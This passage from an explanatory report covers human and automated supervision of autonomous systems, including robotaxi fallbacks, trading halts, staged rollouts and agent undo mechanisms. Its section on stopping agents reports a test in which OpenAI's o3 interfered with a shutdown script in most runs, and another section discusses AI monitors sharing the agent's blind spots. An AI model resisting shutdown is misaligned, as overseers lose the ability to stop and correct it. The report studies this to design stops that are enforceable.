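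Laboratory results on this point are not encouraging. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes the tendency to miss rare targets as particularly stubborn. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve detection compared with having two people read each image.

Planted cases can also mislead screeners. Buser and colleagues warn that a screener who suspects a bag, and then learns that it holds no planted item, may assume it is harmless. Airports therefore still need testers with real objects. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had screeners rate 600 planted images, and 34 percent looked wrong in some way, such as a bomb that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe or a gun lying where no attacker would hide it. These flaws seem to have little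 effect on detection. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) estimated that if badly aligned items were removed, screeners would miss 12.8 percent of planted threats instead of 11.7 percent.

For the example fleet, planting cases at 3 percent would add 180 requests an hour, or one and a half people's work. The supervisors can handle that on a normal day, but the system should stop planting cases as soon as a queue forms.

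### Hours, breaks and practice

European rules limit airport screeners to 20 minutes of continuous X-ray work. The limit seems to come from laboratory research on vigilance and not from studies of screening, according to *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023). In that study, which ran for four months, 22 screeners could work for up to an hour and stop early if they wished, while 19 others kept to the usual 20 minutes. The first group's detection rate held steady through a session at low and average workloads. It fell only when bags came quickly, because the screeners sped up to keep pace. In an earlier study cited in the paper, screeners who handled more than 5.4 images a minute found 94 percent of planted items at first and 87 percent after half an hour.

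A much larger study of cancer screening had a similar result. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) analyzed the mammograms of more than a million women, read by 360 experts who chose their own pace and breaks. After 200 cases, the experts found cancers at the same rate as at the start but recalled fewer women for further tests, 3.2 percent instead of 4.7. Most of the avoided recalls would have been false alarms. A smaller Norwegian study found a slight drop in cancers detected, so the result may depend on how cautious the readers are to begin with.

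Both studies suggest that an employer should limit the pace of work at least as carefully as the hours. During a blackout, a remote assistant faces the dangerous combination of a long session and a rising queue. Waymo lets its agents log out for a break whenever they like and reassigns their requests. This resembles the mammography arrangement, but it works only if another agent is free. May Mobility requires ten minutes' rest after every 75 minutes of work. Aurora has its staff leave their workstations during breaks.

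This evidence covers sessions of a few hours at most, so it doesn't justify a 12-hour night shift like Aurora's. *Shift Work, Safety and Productivity* (Folkard and Tucker, 2003) pooled studies of industrial injuries and found the risk about 30 percent higher on night shifts than on morning shifts. The jobs were mostly physical, but people who watch screens get tired at night too.

Regular manual work addresses both complacency and fading skill. In *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems*, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) gave a monitoring task back to people for ten minutes in the middle of a session. The participants caught more of the automation's failures afterward. The best evidence on skill is correlational. In *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) had 126 airline pilots fly an approach by hand in a simulator, and recent practice predicted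 their precision better than total experience did.

The engineer who supervises the maintenance agent could restore a server by hand once a month. Remote assistants don't drive the car, so they can practice on recordings instead. Waymo trains its staff on replays of real events. May Mobility turns badly handled sessions into training simulations. Neither company has published results.

### A second person

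A second reviewer helps most when the first one's mistakes are random. *Errors in visual search* reports that people missed clearly visible targets almost completely at random, so a second person would probably catch them. People more often miss the same targets when the targets are hard to see. In English breast screening, two experts independently examine every woman's images. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* cites a laboratory version of this double reading in which working in pairs significantly reduced misses.

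A second reviewer adds little protection if each reviewer relies on the other. Suppose one reviewer misses 20 of 100 dangerous commands. An equally good second reviewer, working independently, would miss only 4 of those 20. If the second reviewer checks only half of the commands the first approved and passes the rest unchecked, 12 get past both. If the first reviewer then relaxes too and misses 30, the number rises to 18, almost as many as the first reviewer originally missed alone.

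Skitka, Mosier and colleagues (2000), in *Automation Bias and Errors*, found that two-person crews in a simulated cockpit were as likely as people working alone to follow a wrong instruction from the automation, and as likely to miss an event that it failed to report. Training about automation bias reduced the first kind of error but not the second.

An operator can keep the second reviewer independent by hiding the first reviewer's answer until both have responded. Using two reviewers at least doubles the staff time, and the decision has to wait for the slower one, so it suits only rare and irreversible actions. In the school bus example, a PASS answer could require a second reviewer whenever the car's software still detects a stop arm.

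### AI help for the supervisor

A second model is cheaper than a second person and doesn't get bored. In Anthropic's test with planted commands, its automatic monitor stopped far more of them than the human testers did. Clearer records of an agent's steps have helped less. The clearer record that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested hardly improved people's accuracy.

The main problem with a second model is that it may make the same mistakes as the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) found that models used as judges favored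 models similar to themselves. These results are worrying, though both studies used benchmark questions instead of an agent's actions, so the figures don't apply directly to supervising agents.

Engineers should test a reviewer model on mistakes that the agent really made, because it may miss more of those than of errors that engineers plant. Suppose a reviewer misses 10 percent of planted errors, and 40 of the agent's next 100 harmful mistakes come from misunderstandings that both models are prone to. If the reviewer misses half of those 40 and 10 percent of the other 60, it misses 26 in total, rather than the 10 its owner would expect from the planted errors.

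Giving the reviewer different evidence may help more than choosing a different model. A model from another company would also have missed the deleted orders if it had read only the tool's reply in the sample log, but the same model could have found them in a report from a sandbox run.

People can also rely on a machine's work as they do on a colleague's. In *Lean Back or Lean In?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023), people inspected images of circuit boards. Those who believed that a robot had already checked the boards found, on average, 3.3 of the defects it had missed, compared with 4.2 for people working alone. A label such as "no problems found" could have the same effect, so for the most dangerous actions the supervisor should examine the action before seeing the reviewer's verdict.

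### Authority to stop, and what it costs to use it

A supervisor who sees the problem may still hesitate to act. Waymo told Senator Markey in a letter that it measures its remote agents on correctness and handling time, and that it imposes "instant decertification for mistakes" until the agent has completed remedial training. The threat of decertification may encourage caution, but measuring handling time can discourage it. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 5 percent chance that children are boarding a bus. If auditors review one session in ten, a quick "pass" has a 0.5 percent chance of being found to be a mistake in an audit, while a careful look always adds to the agent's handling time. Waymo doesn't disclose how it weighs correctness against handling time or whether a needless wait counts as a mistake.

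Aurora says it investigates how errors happen, may change the tool or the process in response, and forbids retaliation against staff who report fatigue or a safety concern. US rules for offshore oil platforms go further by giving everybody on board the authority to stop work that poses an imminent danger, without fear of reprisal.

Employers need such a rule because even a good supervisor's stops will usually turn out to be unnecessary. By the same calculation as for reviews, a stop that costs $200 and would prevent a $50,000 loss is worth making whenever the chance of that loss is above 0.4 percent. At that threshold, 249 of 250 stops are unnecessary. If a manager counts each of them as an error, the supervisor will soon not stop the system at all.

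In the laboratory, *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that reward reduced the tendency to miss rare targets, and some airports reward or penalize screeners according to their scores on planted items. But people paid for finding planted items may concentrate on whatever makes those items look artificial. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend that the person who approves an action should not benefit from it. For example, a developer who needs an agent's change before a deadline is a poor judge of whether it is safe.

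Sometimes the people who see the danger have no authority over the system. In late 2025, authorities in Texas asked Waymo to suspend service in school districts because its cars kept passing stopped school buses. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that the company declined, saying its November software update was sufficient and had made the cars better than human drivers in these situations. About five weeks later, the remote agent in Michigan gave the wrong answer about the bus in Austin. A suspension would have prevented that mistake, which the update could not have done. An operating agreement could name an outside body that can impose a short pause, say during school pickup hours, while the company and its critics argue about the data.

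### Which remedies have evidence from real work

| Remedy | Weakness it addresses | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks at the worker's choice, with a limit on pace | Fading attention, hurried checks | Field studies in airports and cancer screening |
| Planted test cases | Missing rare events | Field evidence that scores predict detection; none that planting keeps people alert |
| Independent second reviewer | Random misses | Routine use in cancer screening; laboratory comparisons |
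| Regular manual work | Complacency, lost skill | One laboratory experiment; a correlation among pilots |
| Judgment before the suggestion | Automation bias | Small study with professionals; larger one with volunteers |
| Display of uncertainty | Slow takeover | Driving simulator; no gain in accuracy elsewhere |
| Explanations | Uncritical approval | Laboratory only, with results in both directions |
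| Second-model review | Too much to read | One company's test; benchmark studies of shared errors |
| Reworked request screen | Careless answers | Plausibility |
| No penalty for needless stops | Reluctance to intervene | Plausibility |

The two remedies at the bottom cost little and are easy to reverse, so an operator can reasonably adopt them now and compare the results with the old arrangement. Assigning a second person to every request is expensive enough to need a trial first.

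## Stop the system, fall back or return to an earlier version

Stopping a system can do harm, so a supervisor with full authority to stop it still has to choose how. On March 1, 2026, a Waymo car blocked a street in downtown Austin while an ambulance was trying to reach the victims of a shooting. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that the ambulance had to take another route. A police officer moved the car within two minutes of arriving, and officials saw no significant effect on the response. By then the city's school district had been complaining for months that Waymo cars drove past stopped school buses instead of waiting.

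### Ways to stop one running system

An operator has four basic choices when something goes wrong:

| Choice | Safest when | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Continue with reduced function | The fault affects one part and the rest can work without it | The fault is wider than it looks |
| Pause in place | Waiting is harmless | The system blocks others or leaves work half done |
| Move to a fallback state | Staying put is dangerous and the system can still sense and steer | The move relies on whatever has just failed |
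| Cut power | Nobody can trust the controls, and the machine comes to rest safely without them | Loads fall, steering goes, records vanish |

The right fallback depends on what the system is doing and what, if anything, has failed. A robotaxi with a broken side camera might finish its trip on a route without lane changes. A maintenance agent waiting for approval can pause all night. A truck whose lidar is failing on a freeway should pull onto the shoulder while it can still detect it. Cutting power is a good way to stop a conveyor belt, but it would make a drone in flight fall.

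IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of industrial machines, makes similar distinctions between three categories of stop. A category 0 stop cuts power immediately. A category 1 stop brakes the machine under control and then cuts power, while a category 2 stop brakes it but leaves the power on so that it can hold its position. A robot arm carrying a heavy part may drop it in a category 0 stop unless the arm has brakes that engage when power is lost. Anyone giving a supervisor a stop button should therefore first check what the machine does without power.

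### The Cruise crash of October 2023

At 9:29 p.m. on October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing against the signal. The impact threw her in front of an empty robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi ran over her, stopped, and then drove off again with her underneath. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, pieced together a timeline from two reports that Cruise had commissioned:

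| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The other car, a Nissan, hits the woman at 21.7 mph |
| −0.8 | She enters the robotaxi's lane 21.5 feet ahead; braking now would avoid her |
| −0.3 | Software correctly classifies her as a pedestrian for the last time |
| 0 | Robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph; software registers a side impact |
| 0.2 | Left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | Robotaxi comes to a stop |
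| 1.83 | Robotaxi moves off to pull over |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect while the car is still moving |
| 5.8 | Software responds to wheel slip by slowing the car to a stop |
| 8.8 | Robotaxi stops for good, having dragged her about 20 feet |

She survived with severe injuries. Without the wheel slip, the car might have gone on for up to 100 feet.

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that after a collision, the software either pulled the car out of traffic or kept it where it was, depending on who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. In this case, the car pulled over because the software had misclassified a frontal collision as a side impact. CarSifu's *How GM's Cruise robotaxi tech failures led it to drag pedestrian* lists three errors that the engineering consultancy Exponent found: the software lost track of the pedestrian's location, misidentified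 which part of the car hit her, and had the wrong position for the car itself.

The pull-over was a fallback maneuver, meant to bring the car to its minimal risk condition. Koopman points out that the driving standard SAE J3016 defines this only as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. It need not be the condition with the lowest risk. At 1.78 seconds the car was already stopped, and the maneuver made things worse.

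The fallback went wrong because it relied on the same perception that had just lost track of the woman. Other evidence in the car contradicted that perception, since the software had tracked her for more than half a minute before the crash and a side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout. A fallback that involves movement therefore needs its own check of the situation. Before moving after a collision, the software could check that it has accounted for every person it was tracking nearby, that the space around and under the car is clear, and that the wheels respond normally. If any check failed or couldn't run, the car would stay still until a person had looked.

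Koopman recommends that a car wait briefly for remote assistance after a collision, even if it blocks the road. Cruise's remote staff connected within five seconds, so a wait of 15 seconds would have let them see the scene before the car moved. Instead, they connected when the maneuver had about four seconds left, and their video was slightly delayed.

Waiting isn't always safer, though. Suppose one collision in 500 leaves somebody under or against the car, and moving off then does harm equivalent to $2 million. Moving at once would do an average of $4,000 in harm per collision. On a 25-mile-per-hour street, waiting half a minute might cost a few dollars in delays and add a tiny risk of a second crash. In an unlit freeway lane, the same wait might carry a one-in-50 chance of a second crash with an average loss of $1 million, for an expected loss of $20,000. These figures are invented, but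 they show why one rule for all roads would be a mistake.

Cruise's software update would have kept the car stationary in the October 2 crash. Cruise's recall report describes a change to the collision-detection software but no rule requiring a car to wait for a person. Koopman suspects that public criticism of Cruise cars that had stalled and blocked traffic influenced the original design. If so, complaints about stopped cars contributed to a design that let a car move when it should have stayed still.

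Information also moved slowly inside the company. The remote staff, contractors in Arizona, could see and hear the collision almost immediately. But Cruise first classed it as minor, raised it to major after two hours, and did not clearly record the dragging in its crisis channel until 3:45 the next morning. A bystander called 911. Cruise left the dragging out of its first reports to the federal regulator.

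### Stopping an agent part-way through a task

A software agent can't run anybody over when it stops, but it can leave work half done. Say the maintenance agent is moving 500 customer records by deleting each one from an old table and then writing it to a new one. If somebody kills the program between the two operations, a record disappears. Databases prevent this by combining the operations into an atomic step, which either completes in full or has no effect. An orderly stop goes as follows:

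1. **Refuse new work.** The gateway blocks any command that hasn't started.
2. **Finish or cancel the current atomic step.** The gateway allows a few seconds for this, then tells the database to cancel the step and restore the previous state.
3. **Revoke credentials.** This includes any copies that the agent has passed to scripts or other agents.
4. **Halt subordinate processes.** These are the scripts, scheduled jobs, queued messages and other agents that the first agent started.
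5. **Preserve state and records.** An engineer copies the working files, the queue and the logs before anyone restarts or cleans up the machine.

If the current step is doing the damage, stopping it comes before sorting out half-finished work. An engineer who sees an agent deleting the wrong table should first cancel the deletion and revoke the agent's credentials.

Revocation may not take effect at once. Some services accept any token that has a valid signature and hasn't expired, without checking with the issuer whether it has been revoked. A script with a copy of a one-hour token could therefore keep working for most of an hour after revocation. Short token lifetimes limit this delay, and so does a network rule that cuts off the script's machine.

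Processes that the agent started are easy to miss when shutting it down. Many servers restart a failed program automatically, so a process that an engineer kills may be running again seconds later. A scheduled job may not start until midnight, so an operator checking earlier won't see it running. The operator needs a list of everything the agent has launched or scheduled, and can compile it from the links between entries in the audit trail.

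The stop also has to work without the model's cooperation. In 2025 Palisade Research gave OpenAI's o3 a series of math problems and warned it that a script would shut the machine down before it finished. The model interfered with the script in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when it was told to allow the shutdown. That model is old now and the tests were contrived, but a typed request to stop still depends on the model complying, whereas a gateway can enforce the stop by refusing the model's commands.

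After a pause, an agent should read the current state again before it continues. A colleague may have fixed the problem by hand during the pause, and an agent that resumes its old plan could undo the repair.

### Automatic halts in financial markets

Stock exchanges have used automatic halts since the crash of 1987. In the United States, all trading in shares stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7 percent below its previous close, and again if the fall reaches 13 percent. Neither halt applies after 3:25 p.m. If the fall reaches 20 percent, the market closes for the day. Under a separate rule, trading in a single stock stops for five minutes if its price stays for 15 seconds at the edge of a band around its recent average.

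Trading halts give people time to check whether a price reflects news or a malfunction. Some evidence suggests that halts calm markets, but it is hard to interpret because nobody can rerun the same day without the halt.

In the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, US share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour. The joint report of the two federal market regulators describes a five-second automatic pause in trading of the main stock-index futures contract, after which its price stabilized and began to recover. Individual stocks had no such pause, and some traded for a penny. The timing suggests that the pause helped, although the selling might have been running out anyway.

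China had the worst experience with trading halts. In January 2016 it introduced rules that paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5 percent fall and closed the market for the day after a 7 percent fall. The rules closed the market early on two of the first four trading days. On the second of those days, the market reached the 7 percent limit within about two minutes of reopening after the pause. Economists call this a magnet effect, in which traders hurry to sell before a halt traps them. Regulators suspended the rules that night. Prices kept falling later that month without the rules, so the halts were not the only cause of the decline.

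In March 2020, American trading halted on four days after prices fell 7 percent. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded that the halts had worked as intended and found little sign of a magnet effect. The group was judging a system its members had helped to run, but the wider gap between the American thresholds probably did help, since traders who return after a 7 percent fall are a long way from the next halt.

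Halting some parts of a connected system can disrupt the others. On August 24, 2015, the single-stock rule produced nearly 1,300 halts in 471 stocks and funds. Traders struggled to price funds whose underlying shares had stopped trading, and the prices of some funds fell far below the value of their holdings. An operator that halts one agent should check which others are still using its output.

### Staged release and its arithmetic

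An operator that controls a fleet can withdraw or replace a software version everywhere at once, which makes a bad version dangerous and a good correction powerful. In a staged release, the operator gives a new version to a few machines first, watches them, and then expands. If each trip has probability p of showing a fault, the chance of seeing it at least once in n trips is

**P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

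For a 95 percent chance, n has to be about 3/p. A fault that appears once in 10,000 trips therefore needs about 30,000 trips. For a fleet that makes 10,000 trips a day, the time this takes depends on the share of cars with the new version:

| Share of fleet with the new version | Trips a day | Days to 30,000 trips |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 300 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 30 |
| 100% | 10,000 | 3 |

A week at 1 percent would have only a 7 percent chance of revealing this fault. It would still reveal frequent failures, such as one trip in 100. If monitoring detects only half of the faults that occur, all the detection times double.

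Some faults are too rare for any staged release to reveal reliably. Cruise estimated that its post-collision error could cause a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. A fleet would have to drive 30 million to 300 million miles to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one such collision. Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week in October 2025, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), so even it would have needed between 15 weeks and almost three years. Engineers have to look for such faults in simulations and with dummies on a test track.

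The trips also have to include the conditions that matter. A month of driving in July says nothing about school buses.

### Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. On August 1, 2012, it sent faulty orders to the market for 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) traces the failure back nine years.

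Knight's order router split a customer's order, the parent, into smaller child orders for the exchanges. The router contained a function named Power Peg, which Knight stopped using in 2003 but never removed. A counter stopped Power Peg from sending more child orders once the parent was filled. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to another part of the program and didn't test Power Peg again.

In 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange retail program due to start on August 1. The new code was to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. Staff began installing it on July 27, a few servers at a time, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and no written procedure required a check.

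When the market opened, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag activated Power Peg, which kept sending child orders because its counter no longer worked. The router turned 212 parent orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy and had mistakenly sold about $3.15 billion of others.

From 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. As trading began, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, which no automatic control enforced. If the position had grown steadily, it would have passed the limit in under a second. The monitoring screen showed neither the limit nor an alert.

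Engineers then tried to repair the router while it was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Incoming orders still carried the flag, so those servers activated Power Peg too. If orders were spread evenly, the share going to faulty servers rose from one-eighth to 100%. The SEC doesn't estimate how much of the loss came from this step.

Knight's staged installation gave little protection, because the retail program hadn't started. Over several days Knight installed the new code on more and more servers, but none of them received the orders it was written for until all eight did on the same morning. It would have been safer to send a few flagged orders through one server and compare the orders it received with the orders it sent out.

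### What a safe reversal needs

Returning to an earlier version feels like the cautious choice, but Knight's attempt lacked everything that makes it one.

The first requirement for restoring an old version is that it can process whatever the new version has written and whatever other systems now send. Knight restored old code while customers were still sending orders in the new format. To do this safely, it would have had to reject flagged orders, or clear the flag, before changing the servers. With a database, engineers can keep the old format alongside the new one until they are sure they won't need to restore the old version.

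The operator also needs a known good version, meaning one that has worked under present conditions. A version that ran without trouble under other conditions may still fail under these. Knight's old code had run without trouble the week before, but only because no order had activated Power Peg.

Finally, someone has to rehearse the procedure beforehand on a copy of the system, including a check that every machine ends up on the same version. The SEC says a simple double-check of the installation could have revealed the missed server and prevented the event.

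Engineers can disconnect the system while they work out whether a reversal is safe. The SEC found that Knight's technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect. Knight lost an average of about $10 million a minute. Disconnecting after five minutes would have interrupted legitimate business, but even a mistaken disconnection would almost certainly have cost far less than the remaining 40 minutes did.

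The regulator also criticized Knight's response to earlier mistakes. In October 2011, a trading desk used leftover test data to generate live prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system and added an item to a checklist, but didn't ask whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

### Waymo's school-bus recall

Waymo had a fault similar to Cruise's, in which software meant to keep the road clear moved a car that should have stayed still. Waymo's cars have a feature that keeps them from obstructing priority vehicles such as buses. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a release dated August 20, 2025, changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. That change elsewhere in the code made the older feature dangerous, because a car waiting for a stopped school bus could now wrongly calculate that it was in the bus's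 way and drive on.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | Waymo deploys the August release broadly |
| September 22 | First event that Waymo later links to the fault |
| October 17 | Federal regulator opens an investigation after a media report from Atlanta |
| October 30 | Waymo's field safety committee approves an urgent update |
| November 5 | Installation begins; Waymo writes to reassure Austin's school district |
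| November 17 | Installation finishes |
| November 20 | District counts 19 violations and demands a pause |
| December 10 | Waymo files a recall of 3,067 vehicles |
| January 12 and 14, 2026 | District reports further violations |

A small first stage would probably have missed this fault. The district counted an average of 1.5 violations a week. If 5 percent of the cars in Austin had run the new release for four weeks, the chance of at least one violation among them would have been about 26 percent.

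The version before August 20 didn't show the behavior, so rolling back was an option once engineers had identified the cause in October. Waymo's report describes only a fix through a new release. Waymo may have had good reasons not to roll back, since returning to an older release also removes every other correction made since, some of which may prevent crashes. But 18 days passed between the decision to update and the last installation, and during that time children were getting on and off buses every school day.

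Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), the district's letter to Waymo, says that five of the 19 violations happened after Waymo gave its assurance on November 5 that updates were in place. In one, a car passed a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The five violations are good evidence that Waymo gave this assurance too early. They are weak evidence that the new software failed, because installation had only begun on November 5 and some of the cars may not have had the update.

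The January violations are harder to explain away, although in one of them a remote assistant gave the car a wrong answer. The Texas Tribune reported in March that the district had issued 25 tickets since August. If each violation led to one ticket, there were six more in about 12 school weeks, a third of the earlier rate. The update seems to have reduced violations but not stopped them. Federal investigators may know of more incidents, since Claims Journal reports that most of the ones they have identified came after the update.

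*La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports that, by November 2026, Waymo said it had received no school-bus citation since March. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer vacation, and a citation requires somebody to record the violation. Every Austin school bus carries cameras to record these violations, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*, whereas the reports in Atlanta depended on people who happened to be watching.

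### The dispute over a pause

The district demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until deeper software changes were complete and the company could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Waymo disagreed with the district's assessment of the risk and "respectfully declined to stop operating", according to the district's police chief in WSMV's *Self-driving Waymo vehicles repeatedly passed stopped school buses, officials say* (2025). On November 24, the head of the federal defects office asked in an email titled *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025) whether Waymo had stopped during those hours or planned to, but did not order it to stop. The city couldn't order a pause either, because Texas has barred cities from regulating driverless cars since 2017.

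Waymo had a reasonable argument against the pause. No Waymo car had hit a child at a school bus, and the pause would have covered more than eight hours a day, including both rush hours. Many passengers would have switched to cars with human drivers. Adie Tomer of the Brookings Institution told The Texas Tribune that driverless cars already have a much lower fatality rate. If that holds in Austin, the pause could have caused more injuries than it prevented.

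But a good average doesn't excuse a known fault that the company could isolate. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, points to milder measures, such as putting safety drivers in the cars or avoiding buses whose positions are available online. As far as he knows, Waymo used neither. He also disputes the comparison with human drivers. His rough calculation suggests that Waymo's record around school buses was perhaps ten times worse than theirs. The district's police also told The Texas Tribune that human drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket, whereas the Waymo cars did.

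Waymo responded differently to flooded roads in 2026. The Next Web's *Waymo recalls 3,791 robotaxis after a vehicle drove into a flooded road* (2026) reports that the company tightened its weather limits and updated its maps while engineers worked on a permanent fix. Those interim limits prevented some rides in bad weather. A pause during bus hours would have prevented many more, which may explain the different choice, but the number of rides lost to a pause doesn't measure how dangerous the fault is.

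### Criteria for standing down and resuming

An operator should write its criteria before an incident, when no one is defending a decision or a revenue target. Koopman suggests something like the points on a human driver's license, with repeated dangerous violations forcing a stand-down or a smaller operating domain. The three cases support these triggers:

| Stand down when | Case |
|---|---|
| Someone has suffered severe harm and nobody knows how likely a repeat is | Cruise |
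| Damage is growing faster than engineers can find the cause | Knight |
| A serious violation recurs after the operator has declared it fixed | Waymo |

Cruise kept its fleet running after the crash, and its chief executive called the event extremely rare. The company's later estimate partly supports him. If the fleet drove a million miles during the review, the chance of a repeat was between 1 and 10 percent. But Cruise didn't finish that review until October 23, so it had kept the fleet running without the estimate. California suspended its permits on October 24, and Cruise paused its whole driverless fleet on October 26.

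A stand-down should cover the smallest part of the operation that the operator can separate without relying on the faulty function. For example, the operator can use a clock to enforce bus hours, just as it could use a map to enforce California's freeway restriction.

Before the system resumes, engineers should be able to reproduce the failure in a test, explain it, and show that the corrected version passes that test and the older ones. Someone who isn't responsible for the release date should approve the return. The operator then needs to run the system long enough to show that the fault has become rarer. If there were 1.5 violations a week before the fix, an ineffective fix would have only a 5 percent chance of producing two school weeks without a violation.

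A full pause can't provide that evidence, because parked cars don't encounter buses. The operator could get it by running the cars at bus hours with safety drivers and counting how often a driver had to prevent a violation. No amount of testing could meet the district's condition, which was a guarantee, but two weeks without such an intervention would have given both sides a result they could check.

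The version should return in stages, with a trigger for withdrawing it again. A strict trigger will sometimes withdraw a good fix. If one violation in the first two weeks is enough for withdrawal, a fix that removes 90 percent of violations still has about a one-in-four chance of being withdrawn, while the chance for a fix that removes only half is more than three in four. Where children are crossing the road, catching most of the weaker fixes is a good reason to accept an occasional unnecessary withdrawal.

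## Undo what the system has done

When Knight Capital stopped its faulty router, it still owned billions of dollars of shares it hadn't meant to buy. Stopping a system or restoring an earlier version of its software changes only what the system does next. How far an operator can undo its past actions depends on the kind of action.

### Three classes of action

Some actions, such as an edit to a file under version control, are reversible, meaning that the operator can restore exactly what was there before. Others are compensable, meaning that a new action can offset them but not erase them, as a refund offsets a charge. The rest are irreversible, such as an email that a customer has already read.

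| Action | Class | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Edit a file under version control | Reversible | Let it run |
| Change a database row | Reversible while a restore point lasts | Let it run, after checking that the restore point exists |
| Reserve stock | Compensable at almost no cost | Prepare the release first |
| Charge a card | Compensable, with fees and delay | Prepare the refund first |
| Book a hotel | Compensable until the cancellation deadline | Prepare the cancellation first; cap the total fees |
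| Email a customer | Irreversible | Hold it until the rest of the task has succeeded |
| Delete data that has no other copy | Irreversible | Require approval, or make a copy first |
| Send a medical file to an outsider | Irreversible | Require approval, or forbid it |

Before a charge goes through, the company has to prepare for a possible refund by giving the gateway permission to issue refunds and a place to store the payment number, and by making somebody responsible for refunds that fail.

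The same action can belong to different classes depending on how the system carries it out. Until late April 2026, customers of the hosting company Railway who deleted a storage volume on its website had 48 hours to undo it, but if a program deleted the volume through the API, the interface that programs use, the deletion was immediate and final (Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*). The class can also change with time. A hotel booking may be free to cancel until 6 p.m. the day before and cost a full night after that, so the log should store a deadline with each compensating action.

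Operators can often make an action easier to undo. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a cloud-repair system that moves files to a backup volume instead of deleting them, and refuses any destructive action that it can't make reversible. Similarly, an email held in a queue for ten minutes can be cancelled during that time.

### Returning data to an earlier state

The simplest way to reverse changes is to restore a snapshot, a copy of all the data at one moment. This loses any work done after the snapshot. If snapshots are taken once a day and somebody notices the problem at once, the loss is half a day's work on average and a full day's at worst.

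When damage is discovered late, undoing it loses much more work. Railway keeps daily backups for 6 days, weekly ones for 27 and monthly ones for 89, according to its *Backups* page. If an agent corrupts a table and nobody notices for ten days, every remaining daily backup contains the corruption. The newest clean weekly backup could be up to a week older than the corruption, so restoring it would lose between 10 and 17 days of work. Railway also warns that restoring a backup removes any newer ones, so engineers should try the newest backup that might be clean before going further back.

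A database transaction makes either all of its changes or none of them, and it can hide unfinished work from other users. But it normally covers a single database. Some protocols can extend a transaction across several systems, but every system has to support them, and most email servers and web services don't.

Transactions also suit short jobs better than long ones. While a transaction is open, the database may block other users from changing the same rows, so an agent that reasons for three minutes mid-transaction could keep them waiting. Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, note that long transactions can cause severe slowdowns, or cascading rollbacks in which undoing one piece of work forces the system to undo others. A transaction can also complete without error and still delete the wrong data.

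A third mechanism holds back the effects of an agent's actions until they have been checked. *Cordon* (Chen and Dong, 2026) describes a system in which an agent changes a shadow copy of the data, while its emails and other outgoing actions wait in an outbox. The system checks the whole sequence before it applies or releases anything. This can catch problems that checking each command separately would miss. For example, reading a customer list and sending an email are both ordinary actions, but together they can leak the list.

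An agent can't always wait, though, because it may need a hotel's real confirmation number to plan the next step. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) therefore lets reservations go through immediately, since the system can cancel them, and holds only irreversible steps, such as sending an email. The agent receives a reply that the email is in the queue. If a task ends with two irreversible steps, the first may still go out and the second may fail. No outbox can prevent this unless the outside services offer a way to commit together.

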